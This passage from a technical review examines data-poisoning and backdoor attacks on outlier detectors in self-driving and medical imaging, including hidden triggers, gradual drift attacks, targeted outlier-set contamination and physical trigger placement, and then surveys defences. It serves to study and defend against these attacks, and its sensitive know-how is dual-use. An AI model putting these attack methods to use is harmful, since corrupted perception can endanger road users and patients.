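This could defeat even a separate foundation model if the developer uses the classifier's training images as its reference set. The distance score ignores labels, so the wrong label would not matter. In a sense the detector would be working correctly, because the sofa does resemble the training data.

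### Finding the extra class in a finished network

A company that buys a finished network can't look through the training images, and its own test set probably contains no sofas. Yang, Miller and Kesidis therefore designed a method that needs only the network and 30 clean images of each known class. For each class k, it identifies the features that the network relies on to recognise the class and averages them to get μ_k. It then generates an artificial image z that makes the following sum as small as possible:

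L(z) = C(z) + β · H(z)

C(z) = [max(0, cos(f(z), μ_1)) + … + max(0, cos(f(z), μ_K))] / K

H(z) = −[p_1(z) log p_1(z) + … + p_K(z) log p_K(z)]

C is small when the image's features resemble none of the known classes, and H is small when the network is confident about the label. Both should rarely be small for the same image in a clean network, but they should be for some images in a network that has learned to label sofas as lorries. The search starts from 64 random points, and the method flags the network if any resulting image has a confident label and a C below a threshold.

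The AUROC for telling poisoned networks from clean ones was 89% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on Tiny ImageNet. Two methods designed to find backdoors reached 60% at best. These figures are imprecise because each dataset had only ten clean networks, so one false alarm changes the false-positive rate by ten percentage points. A legitimate but rare variety, such as fire engines among the lorries, might also cause a false alarm if none of the 30 clean images shows one.

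The generated images can help an investigator work out what the attacker added. When the extra class was aeroplanes, the images often contained cross shapes resembling a body and wings, and for ships they showed triangular sails.

### Wrong labels without an attacker

Ordinary labelling mistakes can also damage an outlier detector, even when every training image belongs to a known class. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, most trained with some wrong labels. Some of the errors came from crowd workers who had relabelled the CIFAR images. With 9% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%.

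The table gives the best AUROC that four of the detectors reached with the crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10:

| Detector | No wrong labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 93.6% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% | 87.9% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |

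Mahalanobis distance did better at an error rate of 17% than at 9%, probably because each figure comes from the single best network, not an average. Detectors that use distances between features generally handled the wrong labels best. Nearest-neighbour distance still lost 7 points at the highest error rate, even though its formula uses no labels. The images were the same in every column, so the wrong labels must have changed the features the network learned.

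Random label errors do more harm than human errors at the same rate. If 40% of labels are wrong at random, the best prediction for any familiar image gives the correct class a probability of only 60%, which brings the image's MSP closer to that of an outlier. People make most of their mistakes on confusing images and classes, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that the network can then stay confident about the rest. An attacker who can change labels but not images might therefore do more damage by spreading the changes at random.

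Training methods that preserve accuracy despite wrong labels don't necessarily protect the detector. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared seven such methods, mostly using the energy score. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 17% of them wrong, RRL had an accuracy of 94.6% but an AUROC of only 48.4% on outliers that looked quite different from the training images. PSSCL had an accuracy of 93.6% and an AUROC of 82.6%. However, RRL was the best of the seven on both measures for a collection of mislabelled food photographs. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

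Mao and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence, because these score much like outliers. That can't fully explain the result for RRL. The network misclassified only 5.4% of the familiar images, so even if all of them scored above every outlier, the AUROC for the correctly classified images could be at most about 51%. The detector must have been close to useless on the correctly classified images too.

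Better training can repair part of the damage. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, estimate how often each class receives each wrong label and correct the loss accordingly. They also push the features towards a few shared directions, because features learned from clean labels tend to form compact clusters. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, their detector accepted 27% of outliers when it accepted 95% of inliers, up from 14% with clean labels. Under the same conditions, an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector accepted 50% of outliers. Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks choose images with probably correct labels for each other, accepted 84%.

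Unlike BATOD, ordinary label noise shows up in tests on clean images if the developer measures AUROC as well as accuracy.

### Familiar images in the outlier set

The outliers used for outlier exposure often come from large web collections, and some of those pictures may show the classifier's own classes. If cats are one of those classes and the outlier set includes pictures of them, the classifier learns to assign low confidence to cats.

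Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the effect by mixing familiar images into the outlier set on purpose. They used half of the CIFAR training images as usual and drew the contamination from the other half. The figures are AUROCs for the energy score, averaged over six sets of test outliers:

| Share of familiar images in the outlier set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
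| No outlier exposure | 91.8% | 79.5% |
| 0% | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| 25% | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| 50% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 95.6% | 74.6% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 71.9% |

Outlier exposure tolerates this contamination surprisingly well. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than no exposure only when at least 90% of the supposed outliers were familiar images, and on CIFAR-10 it still helped slightly at 95%.

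A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a certain kind of familiar image has weight a in the ordinary loss and weight b in the outlier term. If the network can't tell the two groups of images apart, the loss is smallest when it gives the correct label a probability of

p_y = (a + b/K) / (a + b)

With ten classes, an outlier weight λ of 0.5 and 50% contamination, a is 1 and b is 0.25, so the best value is 0.82. The best value for a real outlier is still 0.10. The classifier's confidence on familiar images falls, but those images should still rank well below the outliers.

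The experiment used familiar images chosen at random from all classes, which represents accidental contamination. An attacker could imitate it but would do better to concentrate on one kind of image. Suppose pedestrians with umbrellas make up 0.1% of the ordinary training images, and the attacker adds enough of them to make up 1% of the outlier set. Then a is 0.001 and b is 0.005, and the best probability for the correct label falls to 0.25. The detector would probably reject most pedestrians with umbrellas, while the overall AUROC would hardly change. In a design like SMIRK's, the car would not brake for the rejected pedestrians. Fukuda and Aizawa did not test a targeted attack, so this is only a prediction from the loss.

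Their remedy weakens the outlier term for images that the network is confident about. Without it, these images have an especially strong effect. The gradient for the winning class is p − 1/K, which is 0.89 for a ten-class image with a top probability of 0.99 but only 0.45 for one with 0.55. Fukuda and Aizawa replace the logarithm with the first t terms of its series:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

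(The equation in the paper divides by factorials, which would give a different function.) As p approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, but the first 20 terms never add up to more than about 3.6. With 90% contamination on CIFAR-100, this change raised the AUROC from 74.6% to 88.0%. It may help less against an attacker, who could choose familiar images on which the network already has low confidence. The changed term would treat those much like real outliers.

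### A detector that keeps learning

Streets, cameras and scanners change over time, so a developer may let a detector update what it treats as familiar during use. An attacker can exploit this by sending a series of inputs, each unusual but close enough to be accepted, until the detector accepts something it would have rejected at the start.

The idea comes from research on network security. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that measures the distance from an input x to the average c of recent inputs, and rejects x if the distance exceeds a radius r. After accepting an input, it updates the average:

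c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the number of inputs that the average represents. Suppose there is only one feature, c is 0, r is 10 and n is 100. The attacker wants the detector to accept an input at 15, which it currently rejects as too far away. They send an input at 10, the limit, and the average moves to 0 + (10 − 0)/100 = 0.1. The detector now accepts inputs up to 10.1, so the attacker sends one there, and the average moves to 0.2. After 50 such inputs the average reaches 5, and the detector accepts the input at 15.

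In general, i inputs move the average by i/n radii. If the detector keeps all old inputs, each new one counts for less, and the average moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. The input at 15 would then take about 65 steps instead of 50, and an input at 50 would take about 5,360 instead of 400. But such a detector also adapts slowly to real changes.

The example assumes that the attacker supplies every input. If they supply only a share ν, genuine inputs keep pulling the average back. With D as the distance moved so far, in radii, the average change per input is

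[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This reaches zero when D equals ν/(1 − ν), so an attacker with 5% of the inputs can move the average by only about 0.05 radii, however long they continue. To reach the halfway point in the example, they would need a third of all inputs. The limit holds only while the detector accepts the genuine inputs, because rejected inputs don't pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a detector that returns to a safe state and stops updating when false alarms become too frequent. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the attacker with 5% of the inputs could move the average by about 0.06 radii.

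In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) attacked a more complex detector on data from a real backbone network. The detector learns the few directions in which normal traffic varies most and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them. The attacker adds irregular traffic along the route they plan to attack later, which makes large variations there seem normal. Adding 10% to the traffic on that route for one week raised the share of missed attacks from 4% to 24%. When the attacker started small and increased the volume by 5% a week, the chance of evading detection reached 50% after three weeks.

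The researchers called this gradual version "Boiling Frog" poisoning. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain that it worked even though the detector removed all the traffic it had flagged before it was retrained each week. The poisoned traffic it missed stayed in the training data and made the next week's larger dose look more normal. The same group examined defences in *Antidote* (2009).

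Mahalanobis distance on image features has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, an image scored 9 because it lay 3 units from the mean along a feature with a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker's images raised the standard deviation to 2, the score would fall to 2.25 even if the mean stayed the same. Attacking a vision system this way would be harder than adding network traffic, because the attacker has to find images that produce the right features.

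The effect would also depend on the attacker's share of the images. An attacker who supplies one in 1,000 of the images from a carmaker's fleet could move a simple running average by only about 0.001 radii. If selecting unusual images for the updates raised that share to 10%, as in the earlier retraining example, the attacker could move the average by up to 0.11 radii. A detector that adapts to a single clinic's scanner receives far fewer images, so one person with access to the scanner could supply a much larger share.

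## What the vehicle or clinic does once the detector is corrupted

A corrupted outlier score does harm by leading the system to take the wrong action. The system may act on a label it should have rejected because the score is too low, or start an unnecessary fallback because the score is too high.

### An unknown object gets through

Suppose somebody leaves a sofa with an in-trigger on a motorway. As in the ten-class example, the classifier confidently labels it "lorry" and the detector accepts it, so the driving software treats the sofa as an ordinary lorry. The driver gets no alert, and no fallback starts.

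The car may still avoid the sofa, because it should avoid lorries too. A label such as "road" would be much more dangerous, since the car might drive straight into the sofa. BATOD has a separate in-trigger for every known class, so an attacker could in principle pick the label that does the most harm. Raj and Arora describe a less obvious case, in which a sticker makes a network mistake an ambulance for a regular vehicle, and the ambulance loses its right of way.

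*BadDreamer* (2026) traces how a perception error affects a planned manoeuvre. The attack poisons a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop, and a second network plans the car's path from that prediction. The trigger is a particular rider. The planner steered left to avoid the rider when the world model was clean, but went straight on when the poisoned model left the rider out of the predicted scene. The result concerns planned paths, and the system had no outlier detector, but it shows how later software can act on an early error instead of correcting it.

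In a clinic, the harm depends largely on whether a doctor also reads the scan. In the ADNI test of BATOD, the outliers were scans of people with cognitive impairment, so an in-trigger makes the detector treat an abnormal scan as normal. If the software works alone, the patient may go home without a referral. If a radiologist reads every scan, the patient loses only the software's warning, although a scan that seems routine may wait longer to be read.

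### The hazard formula under attack

The earlier hazard formula multiplied the chance of meeting an outlier (0.001) by the chance of a harmful output (0.4) and the detector's miss rate (0.05), which gave 2 in 100,000. Suppose an in-trigger raises the miss rate to 98% and changes nothing else:

0.001 × 0.4 × 0.98 ≈ 39 in 100,000

This is almost 20 times the original rate. Without a detector, the rate would be 40 in 100,000, so the corrupted detector prevents almost nothing. The 98% is an assumption, but the bell-curve estimate for BATOD's in-triggers was higher.

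The calculation also assumes that every outlier carries the trigger. If only one in 100 does, the average miss rate is 5.9%, and the hazard rate rises from 2 to 2.4 in 100,000. But this average understates the risk to people near a triggered object. The attacker has put the object there, so the first factor is 1 for those people. Their risk from the object rises from 2% to 39%, or to 98% if the attacker can choose a label that always leads to harm.

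### Normal input sets off the fallback

An out-trigger on an ordinary vehicle could make the car behind it reject a normal view and brake. Suppose that car is travelling at 108 km/h and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with a second car following 45 metres behind at the same speed. The second driver needs two seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The second car covers 60 metres before it begins to slow down, which is 15 metres more than the gap, so it hits the first car at about 56 km/h.

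Handing control to the driver avoids the sudden stop, but it lets the attacker choose where the driver must take over, for example just before a sharp bend. In SMIRK, where a rejection cancels the emergency brake, an out-trigger on a pedestrian's rucksack could keep the car from braking.

Attackers can also use the perception network to make a car brake needlessly. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* shows a trigger that fills a scene with false detections, and the car might brake for any of them.

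False rejections in a hospital mainly waste doctors' time. In the earlier example, 49 of the 67 rejected scans were false alarms. If an attacker adds out-triggers to 100 of the normal scans and the detector rejects 98 of them, false alarms rise to 142 and total rejections to 160. At five minutes per scan, a doctor would need more than 13 hours to review the rejected scans, of which only 18 would be real outliers.

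Staff might respond by ignoring the rejections or raising the threshold. Either would let more real outliers through, so the attacker could get abnormal scans accepted without an in-trigger. Drivers who have had several pointless handovers may likewise respond more slowly to the next one.

### When people rely on the detector

A corrupted detector can leave people worse off than having no detector if they have come to depend on it. A driver who expects an alert has less reason to watch the road, and a clinic that trusts its software to refuse unsuitable scans may stop checking them first. Engineers who rely on the detector might allow the car to drive faster, or build the classifier to a lower integrity level, as ISO 26262 permits when two redundant elements are sufficiently independent.

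Suppose that an attentive driver without a detector prevents half of the hazards, but a driver who relies on one prevents only 10% of those it misses. The rates are per 100,000 objects:

| System | Hazards before the driver acts | Share the driver prevents | Hazards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Working detector | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |
| Corrupted detector, all outliers triggered | 39.2 | 10% | 35.3 |

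For a triggered object, even a small loss of attention cancels the detector's benefit. The driver would have to prevent at least 49% of the hazards to match the system without a detector. Over all driving, however, the detector would be worth having unless more than about 54% of the outliers carried the trigger. Removing it because of a possible attack could therefore cause more deaths than it prevents.

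The driver percentages are guesses. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine Tesla crashes didn't know the software had reached its limits. That fits the concern about reliance, but it doesn't show how much a silent monitor reduces attention. A carmaker would have to measure that with its own drivers, along with the time they need to regain control.

### Why the operating records look normal

Suppose a fleet's detector checks a million images a day and rejects 5% of them, or 50,000. Even if the images were independent, chance alone would typically move that number by about 200 from day to day. If in-triggers get 20 sofa images past the detector, the count falls by only 20, which nobody would notice amid that variation.

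The log entry for each sofa shows a confident "lorry" label and a low outlier score, just like the entry for a real lorry. If the company saves mainly rejected frames for people to label, it won't keep the sofa images. False rejections leave a record, but each one looks like an ordinary false alarm. Several at the same place would be a better clue that the detector is corrupted.

Tests before deployment have the same blind spot. *Dangerous Cloak* (Al-Sarawi, Surya and Abbott, 2022) concludes from its attacks on object detectors that a validation set alone cannot reveal the backdoor.

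### From a stored image to a printed trigger

BATOD's published triggers would probably not work after being printed and photographed. The out-triggers change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of the brightness range, and the pattern can cover the whole image. An attacker can't put such a pattern on a single object, and sunlight or camera noise could easily hide it. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) warn that lighting, printing and materials can weaken or disable triggers that blend into a picture.

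In BATOD's main tests, software examined each image before choosing a trigger. Somebody with a sticker can't do that, but the attack worked almost as well when Taghavi and Mirzaei picked triggers at random. The AUROC on triggered street scenes rose only from 2.3% to 2.9%.

A visible patch is easier for a camera to capture, but the network may respond to it only at certain positions and sizes. Liu and colleagues trained an object detector with a patch 50 pixels wide in the top-left corner. The attack worked 85% of the time with the patch in that corner, but about 4% of the time on average across positions in the whole image. In another test, success fell from 87% to below 10% when they shrank the patch to 10 pixels. An object looks one fifth as wide at five times the distance, so a patch that works at 10 metres might fail at 50.

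They photographed a mug from many angles and inserted it at different sizes and positions during training. They report that this made the attack much less sensitive to position. However, the attacker controlled the whole training process and poisoned 30% to 70% of the data, far more than BATOD's 10%.

Success rates can also exaggerate the danger. An object detector may give one object two labels, and many studies count the attack as successful if either label is the one the attacker wanted. *BadDet+* tested an older attack that added the false label to over 99% of the triggered objects, but one network still assigned the true label to 76% of them. A car that detects both "pedestrian" and "stop sign" in the same place might well brake for the pedestrian.

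### Real objects in front of a camera

Triggers that are whole objects have worked much better in videos. Al-Sarawi and colleagues used natural objects as triggers to hide people from four kinds of object detector. They report that the attack worked despite changes in movement, distance, angle and lighting in the 19 videos they filmed, which had about 11,800 frames in total.

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used the relative position of two objects as the trigger, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. They altered only the labels, in 1.5% of the training images. They then recorded nine phone videos totalling 17,100 frames. In the six videos that varied the lighting, viewing angle and distance, the person disappeared from the output in at least 96% of frames, at distances of up to 17 metres. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

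A monitor that scores only detected objects, like SMIRK's, would have no score for the undetected person. But the attack would also affect strangers on any rainy day, which gives the developer more chances to discover it. In one video, a network also mislabelled the person in 11% of frames where the umbrella was in the wrong position. The camera stayed still, so the videos don't show what would happen from a moving car.

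Evidence from real roads is weaker. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a traffic cone to shift the output of a lane-detection network sideways. They report a success rate of 57% on 100 photographs with cones, taken by day and night on four closed roads. The rate fell to 45–49% with simulated rain, blur or obstruction. A similar attack with a mud trigger reached 74% on stored images.

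The 57% is a share of points along the lane markings, not of photographs, and it may overstate the effect. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) used the same kind of measure on another set of road images. On one of the four networks tested, two older attacks scored about 53% under every condition, which suggests that even a failed attack can score that high. If the same is true of the closed-road photographs, 57% is only slightly higher than a failed attack would score.

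### Vehicles that moved

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* also reports 180 runs with a small robot car in an indoor model of a road. The robot drove at 1 km/h and used a poisoned network to stay in its lane. The researchers either put stickers with mud patterns on the road or dirtied up to 10% of the camera lens. They counted how often the robot left its lane:

| Camera and lighting | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers | Dirty lens |
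|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, ordinary indoor light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down by 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs. The mud clearly made a difference, but the robot used the poisoned network every time, so the runs don't show how often the same dirt would mislead an unpoisoned one. This limitation matters most for the dirty lens, which could impair any camera system. The robot's low speed also helped the attacker. At ten frames a second, the robot would move less than 3 centimetres between frames, compared with 2 metres for a car at 72 km/h, so its camera could capture each sticker many more times.

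*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) came closer to real driving by testing an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo car in a parking area and on an ordinary road. The trigger made the ground vehicle's network mistake a right turn for a left turn, so the vehicle turned left and hit trees beside the road. The paper gives no success rate for these drives, so the crash shows that the attack can work but not how often.

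In tests on stored images, poisoning 20 of the 3,626 training pictures was enough to shift the predicted direction of travel by an average of 16° to 25° when the trigger was present. On clean images, the error stayed below 3°. A version of the attack that hides the poison in the resizing step worked on the ground vehicle. A person who checks the full-size training picture sees a right turn with the correct label, but when the training software shrinks the picture, it becomes a left turn with the trigger in it.

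Both experiments attacked lane detection directly. No published test appears to have used a physical trigger to corrupt an outlier detector on a moving vehicle.

On a public road, the attacker would also have to place the trigger without getting caught. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) suggests putting it on the back of a parked vehicle or on the road surface, but does not include a road test. *FIGhost* (2025) points out that an ordinary physical trigger affects every target and that somebody has to come back to remove it, which increases the risk of exposure.

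Adding lidar would not necessarily stop such an attack. *MOBA* (2025) uses materials that reflect laser light in a particular way to hide a vehicle from a poisoned lidar network, and reports high success rates on data collected outdoors. But the attacker would have to poison the lidar network as well as the camera network.

### Who could add a trigger to a scan

To add a trigger to a scan's file, an attacker would need access to the scanner, the image archive or the connection between them, perhaps as an employee, a maintenance contractor or an intruder. They could also use that access to replace the entire scan, so a faint trigger is most useful when a doctor might look at the image. The doctor probably wouldn't notice a change of 4/255, but the trigger might not survive if the hospital's software compresses the file, resizes it or adjusts the contrast before classification.

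Patients could add a visible trigger to some images themselves. A pen mark or a plaster on the skin would show up in a photograph, much as a roadside sticker shows up in a vehicle's camera image. This would be much harder with a photograph of the retina, because the patient has no surface to mark.

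## How the detector can be defended

To corrupt an outlier detector through its training data, an attacker has to get bad examples into the dataset and past any cleaning, and the planted behaviour has to survive any inspection of the finished network. A developer can intervene at each of these stages, but most of the available tools are designed to detect attacks on the classifier's labels rather than on the outlier score.

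### Knowing where the images came from

Some large image collections store web links instead of pictures. When a linked domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different pictures to anyone who downloads the collection afterwards. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M this way, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

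A developer can prevent this swap by storing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash doesn't help if the supplier was dishonest from the start, as BATOD assumes. In that case, a record of who supplied each image is more useful. Once investigators confirm a few poisoned images from one supplier, they can remove everything that supplier delivered and retrain, without identifying every poisoned image.

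Simple checks would also catch part of BATOD. Its out-triggers rely on identical copies of a picture with different labels, which a search for duplicates with conflicting labels would find. The attacker could get around this by putting the trigger on many different cat pictures and labelling each at random, because evenly spread labels are enough to make the network's predictions uncertain. With ten classes, about nine in ten of those labels would be wrong, so a person checking a sample would probably notice.

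In-triggers are harder to find by eye because the labels stay correct. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. When the attacker had altered the image but not the label, the annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples.

### Cleaning the training set

Many cleaning methods compare the training data with a set of images verified as clean. According to Han and colleagues, these methods need between 100 and 10,000 verified images, and five representative ones failed when less than 1% of the verified set was poisoned.

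SAGE, their own method, needs far fewer images but also requires some confirmed poison. For CIFAR-10 it uses 22 verified images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, turns every image into features. The software then estimates the probability that training image i is poisoned:

g_i = Σ_j exp(τ · cos(z_i, z_j)) · g_j / Σ_j exp(τ · cos(z_i, z_j))

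The sums run over the verified images, z stands for an image's features, and g_j is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ controls how much more weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes any image whose g_i is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and a training image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with both confirmed poisons and 0.5 with all 20 clean images. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is 95%, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity with the poisons were only 0.6, the estimate would be 27% and the image would stay.

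In one group of tests, the attacker slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, without changing their labels, to make the network mislabel a single chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and a third to a half of those images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, whereas the two strongest had succeeded in 75% to 100% without cleaning. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. A rival method, EPIC, also held the attack's success rate to 5% in one of these tests but discarded 40% of the training data.

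SAGE did less well against backdoors. Before cleaning, four attacks that poisoned 1% of the training set succeeded on 90% to 94% of triggered images, and after cleaning they still succeeded on 13% to 46%. A backdoor that works almost half the time is still dangerous in a car because the camera may capture the trigger in dozens of frames.

Han and colleagues measured labels, not outlier scores. BATOD would be difficult for their method because, with ten classes, it uses ten in-triggers and ten out-triggers, and two confirmed poisons could represent only two of those 20 patterns. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned images more varied to avoid detection, which they have not tested. They also warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical images because it learned its features from everyday photographs.

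Cleaning could also harm the detector. SAGE discarded roughly 270 to 510 clean images per dataset in the first group of tests. If a cleaning method tends to remove unusual examples of known classes, such as pedestrians carrying large objects, the network trains on fewer of them, and the detector may later reject similar images.

A different filter looks for visible patches. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) cuts training images into slices and rebuilds each slice with an autoencoder. A high reconstruction error suggests an added patch. The paper reports that this separated clean from poisoned images better than existing methods in tests with pictures of military and civilian vehicles. The developer can train the autoencoder on a different kind of image instead of the suspect dataset. The filter suits triggers like the white squares in BadSAD, but BATOD's much fainter out-triggers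 would probably add too little error to notice.

### Scanning a finished network

A company that buys a trained network often can't see the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the network itself. For each class, a widely used scanner called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network give every image that class's label, as *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) explains. In a clean network, these changes should be similar in size for all classes. If a backdoor makes the network label images "bird", a smaller change is enough for that class, and the scanner flags that class as an anomaly.

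A search for a backdoor's target class can miss a backdoor aimed at rejection. An out-trigger lowers the network's confidence without changing the label, so it has no target class. BATOD's in-triggers do favour particular classes, but each class has its own trigger, so no class necessarily stands out.

Mirzaei and colleagues measured how much the scanners depend on a backdoor having a single target class, using collections of networks that were half clean and half backdoored. When each backdoor had one target class, Neural Cleanse classified 55.0% of the networks correctly, barely better than guessing. When the target depended on the image's original class, it classified only 23.1% correctly.

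Later scanners often rely on the same assumption. *No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that came second in an international contest with 78% accuracy. For each class, it adjusts the network's internal activations to maximize the network's confidence in that class. It flags the network if the highest confidence is too far above the rest, which works only if one class is unusual.

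*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* presents DistScan, which scans for backdoors without searching for a trigger. It runs an object detector on clean images, counts how often each class appears among the preliminary detections, and compares these shares with the class shares in the training data. A large difference suggests that poisoning has changed which classes the network tends to predict. DistScan classified 97% of 288 networks correctly, although the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on those same networks. A version for classifiers might miss BATOD, because BATOD spreads the contradictory labels evenly over the classes and need not favour any of them.

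### Using outliers as probes

Mirzaei and colleagues built a scanner, TRODO, that tests how easily a network accepts outliers. It starts with images that should look unfamiliar, such as heavily distorted training pictures. It then changes their pixels in whichever direction raises MSP, up to a fixed total amount, and averages the rise over n images:

R = [(MSP(x̃_1) − MSP(x_1)) + … + (MSP(x̃_n) − MSP(x_n))] / n

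Here x̃_i is the altered version of x_i. A backdoored network should show a larger rise, because it was trained to produce high-confidence outputs when a small pattern is present, and the altered pixels may imitate that pattern. The permitted change is just large enough to raise the average MSP to 0.50 in a clean comparison network. In an invented ten-class example, MSP rises from 0.10 to 0.50 in the clean network, so R is 0.40. If the same procedure raises a suspect network's MSP from 0.10 to 0.85, R is 0.75 and the scanner would probably flag it.

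| Networks tested | TRODO with some clean training images | TRODO without them | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors with one target class | 90.7% | 79.4% | 55.0% |
| Backdoors with many target classes | 87.5% | 79.2% | 23.1% |

TRODO's accuracy, the share of networks it judges correctly, hardly depends on the number of target classes, which makes it the most promising of these scanners against in-triggers. However, it reached only 61.3% on the most recent round of TrojAI, a public set of test networks. An attacker who controlled training and knew about the scanner could also lower its accuracy, in the worst case from 87.5% to 75.9%.

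The choice of probes also affects accuracy. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% with distorted pictures from a collection of similar objects, but 82.6% with distorted house numbers. A hospital would presumably need probes that resemble its own scans.

Even 90.7% accuracy would produce many false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one purchased network in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner is equally accurate on clean and backdoored networks. Out of 1,000 networks, it would flag nine of the ten backdoored ones and 92 of the 990 clean ones. Most flagged networks would be clean, so a flag would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove an attack.

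TRODO searches only for changes that make outliers acceptable. Mirzaei and colleagues tested it on backdoors that change labels, but not on one that forces rejections. A scanner for out-triggers could start with familiar images and search for changes that lower MSP. But Stoica and colleagues found such changes in ordinary networks too in their evasion tests, so a large fall in confidence would be weak evidence of poisoning.

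A better sign might be one pattern that lowers confidence on many different images. The search method in *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), which needs only the network's outputs, could perhaps be adapted to find such a pattern. It begins with a random trigger, changes it slightly and keeps the change if more images get the attacker's label. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse trigger, to avoid settling on a poor solution. A developer could instead score each trigger by how many images the detector rejects while the label stays the same. *DeBackdoor* reports almost perfect results in its own tests, but those tests covered triggers that change the label, and the defender has to choose the general types of trigger to look for.

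### Repairing the network

A developer who finds a backdoor can retrain on cleaner data or try to remove it from the existing network. The usual repairs work in different ways:

- Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the trigger. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the rest a little further.
- Distillation first makes a teacher by training a copy of the network on clean images. It then trains the original to imitate the teacher's internal responses.
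- Unlearning searches for patterns that cause errors, or isolates suspicious training images, and trains the network to stop responding to them.

These repairs do help a detector against some older backdoors. Taghavi and Mirzaei applied one of them, NPD, to a network with a simple patch backdoor. NPD adds a small filtering layer, and it raised the AUROC on triggered street scenes from 55.3% to 77.0%, close to the 78.6% on clean scenes. None of the seven repairs came close to that result against BATOD.

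The design of ABL, one of the seven, suggests a reason. ABL looks for training images with unusually low loss early in training, because networks tend to learn an ordinary backdoor quickly. BATOD's contradictory labels keep the loss high, so ABL would probably miss the poisoned images.

A repair can also fail without anyone noticing, because a BATOD network looks healthy on clean images both before and after it.

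### Training against small changes

Another group of methods trains the detector to withstand altered inputs. In 2020, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *ATOM*, added an extra "outlier" class to the classifier and used its probability as the outlier score. During training, the software alters some known outliers so that they look as familiar as possible, and the network learns to reject them anyway. The loss is

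L = mean over inliers of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [max_δ −log p_(K+1)(x′ + δ)]

where class K + 1 is the outlier class and δ is a small change to the pixels. ATOM also concentrates on difficult outliers. In each round for CIFAR-10, it scores 400,000 candidates, sorts them from most to least familiar and trains on 100,000 from near the familiar end.

When an attacker altered the test outliers, ATOM had an AUROC of 88.9%, compared with 0.3% for plain outlier exposure. But only outliers were altered in its training. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) let the attacker alter inliers too, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. ATOM's AUROC fell to 24.4% in their summary table and 5.1% in their detailed one. They don't explain the discrepancy, but both figures are far below chance.

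The RODEO method generates outliers that resemble the familiar images. It finds words related to the class name, or adds phrases such as "broken" and "with a scratch" to it. An image generator then gradually changes a familiar image to match the new description. RODEO discards results that still look too much like the original class, and trains the network on altered versions of both the familiar images and the remaining outliers.

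The generated outliers made a very large difference on brain MRI scans. These are AUROCs, with the attacker changing pixel values by at most 2/255:

| Method | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| RODEO | 76.3% | 68.4% |
| The same training with a fixed set of ImageNet outliers | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| MSAD, the best detector on clean scans | 99.9% | 1.5% |

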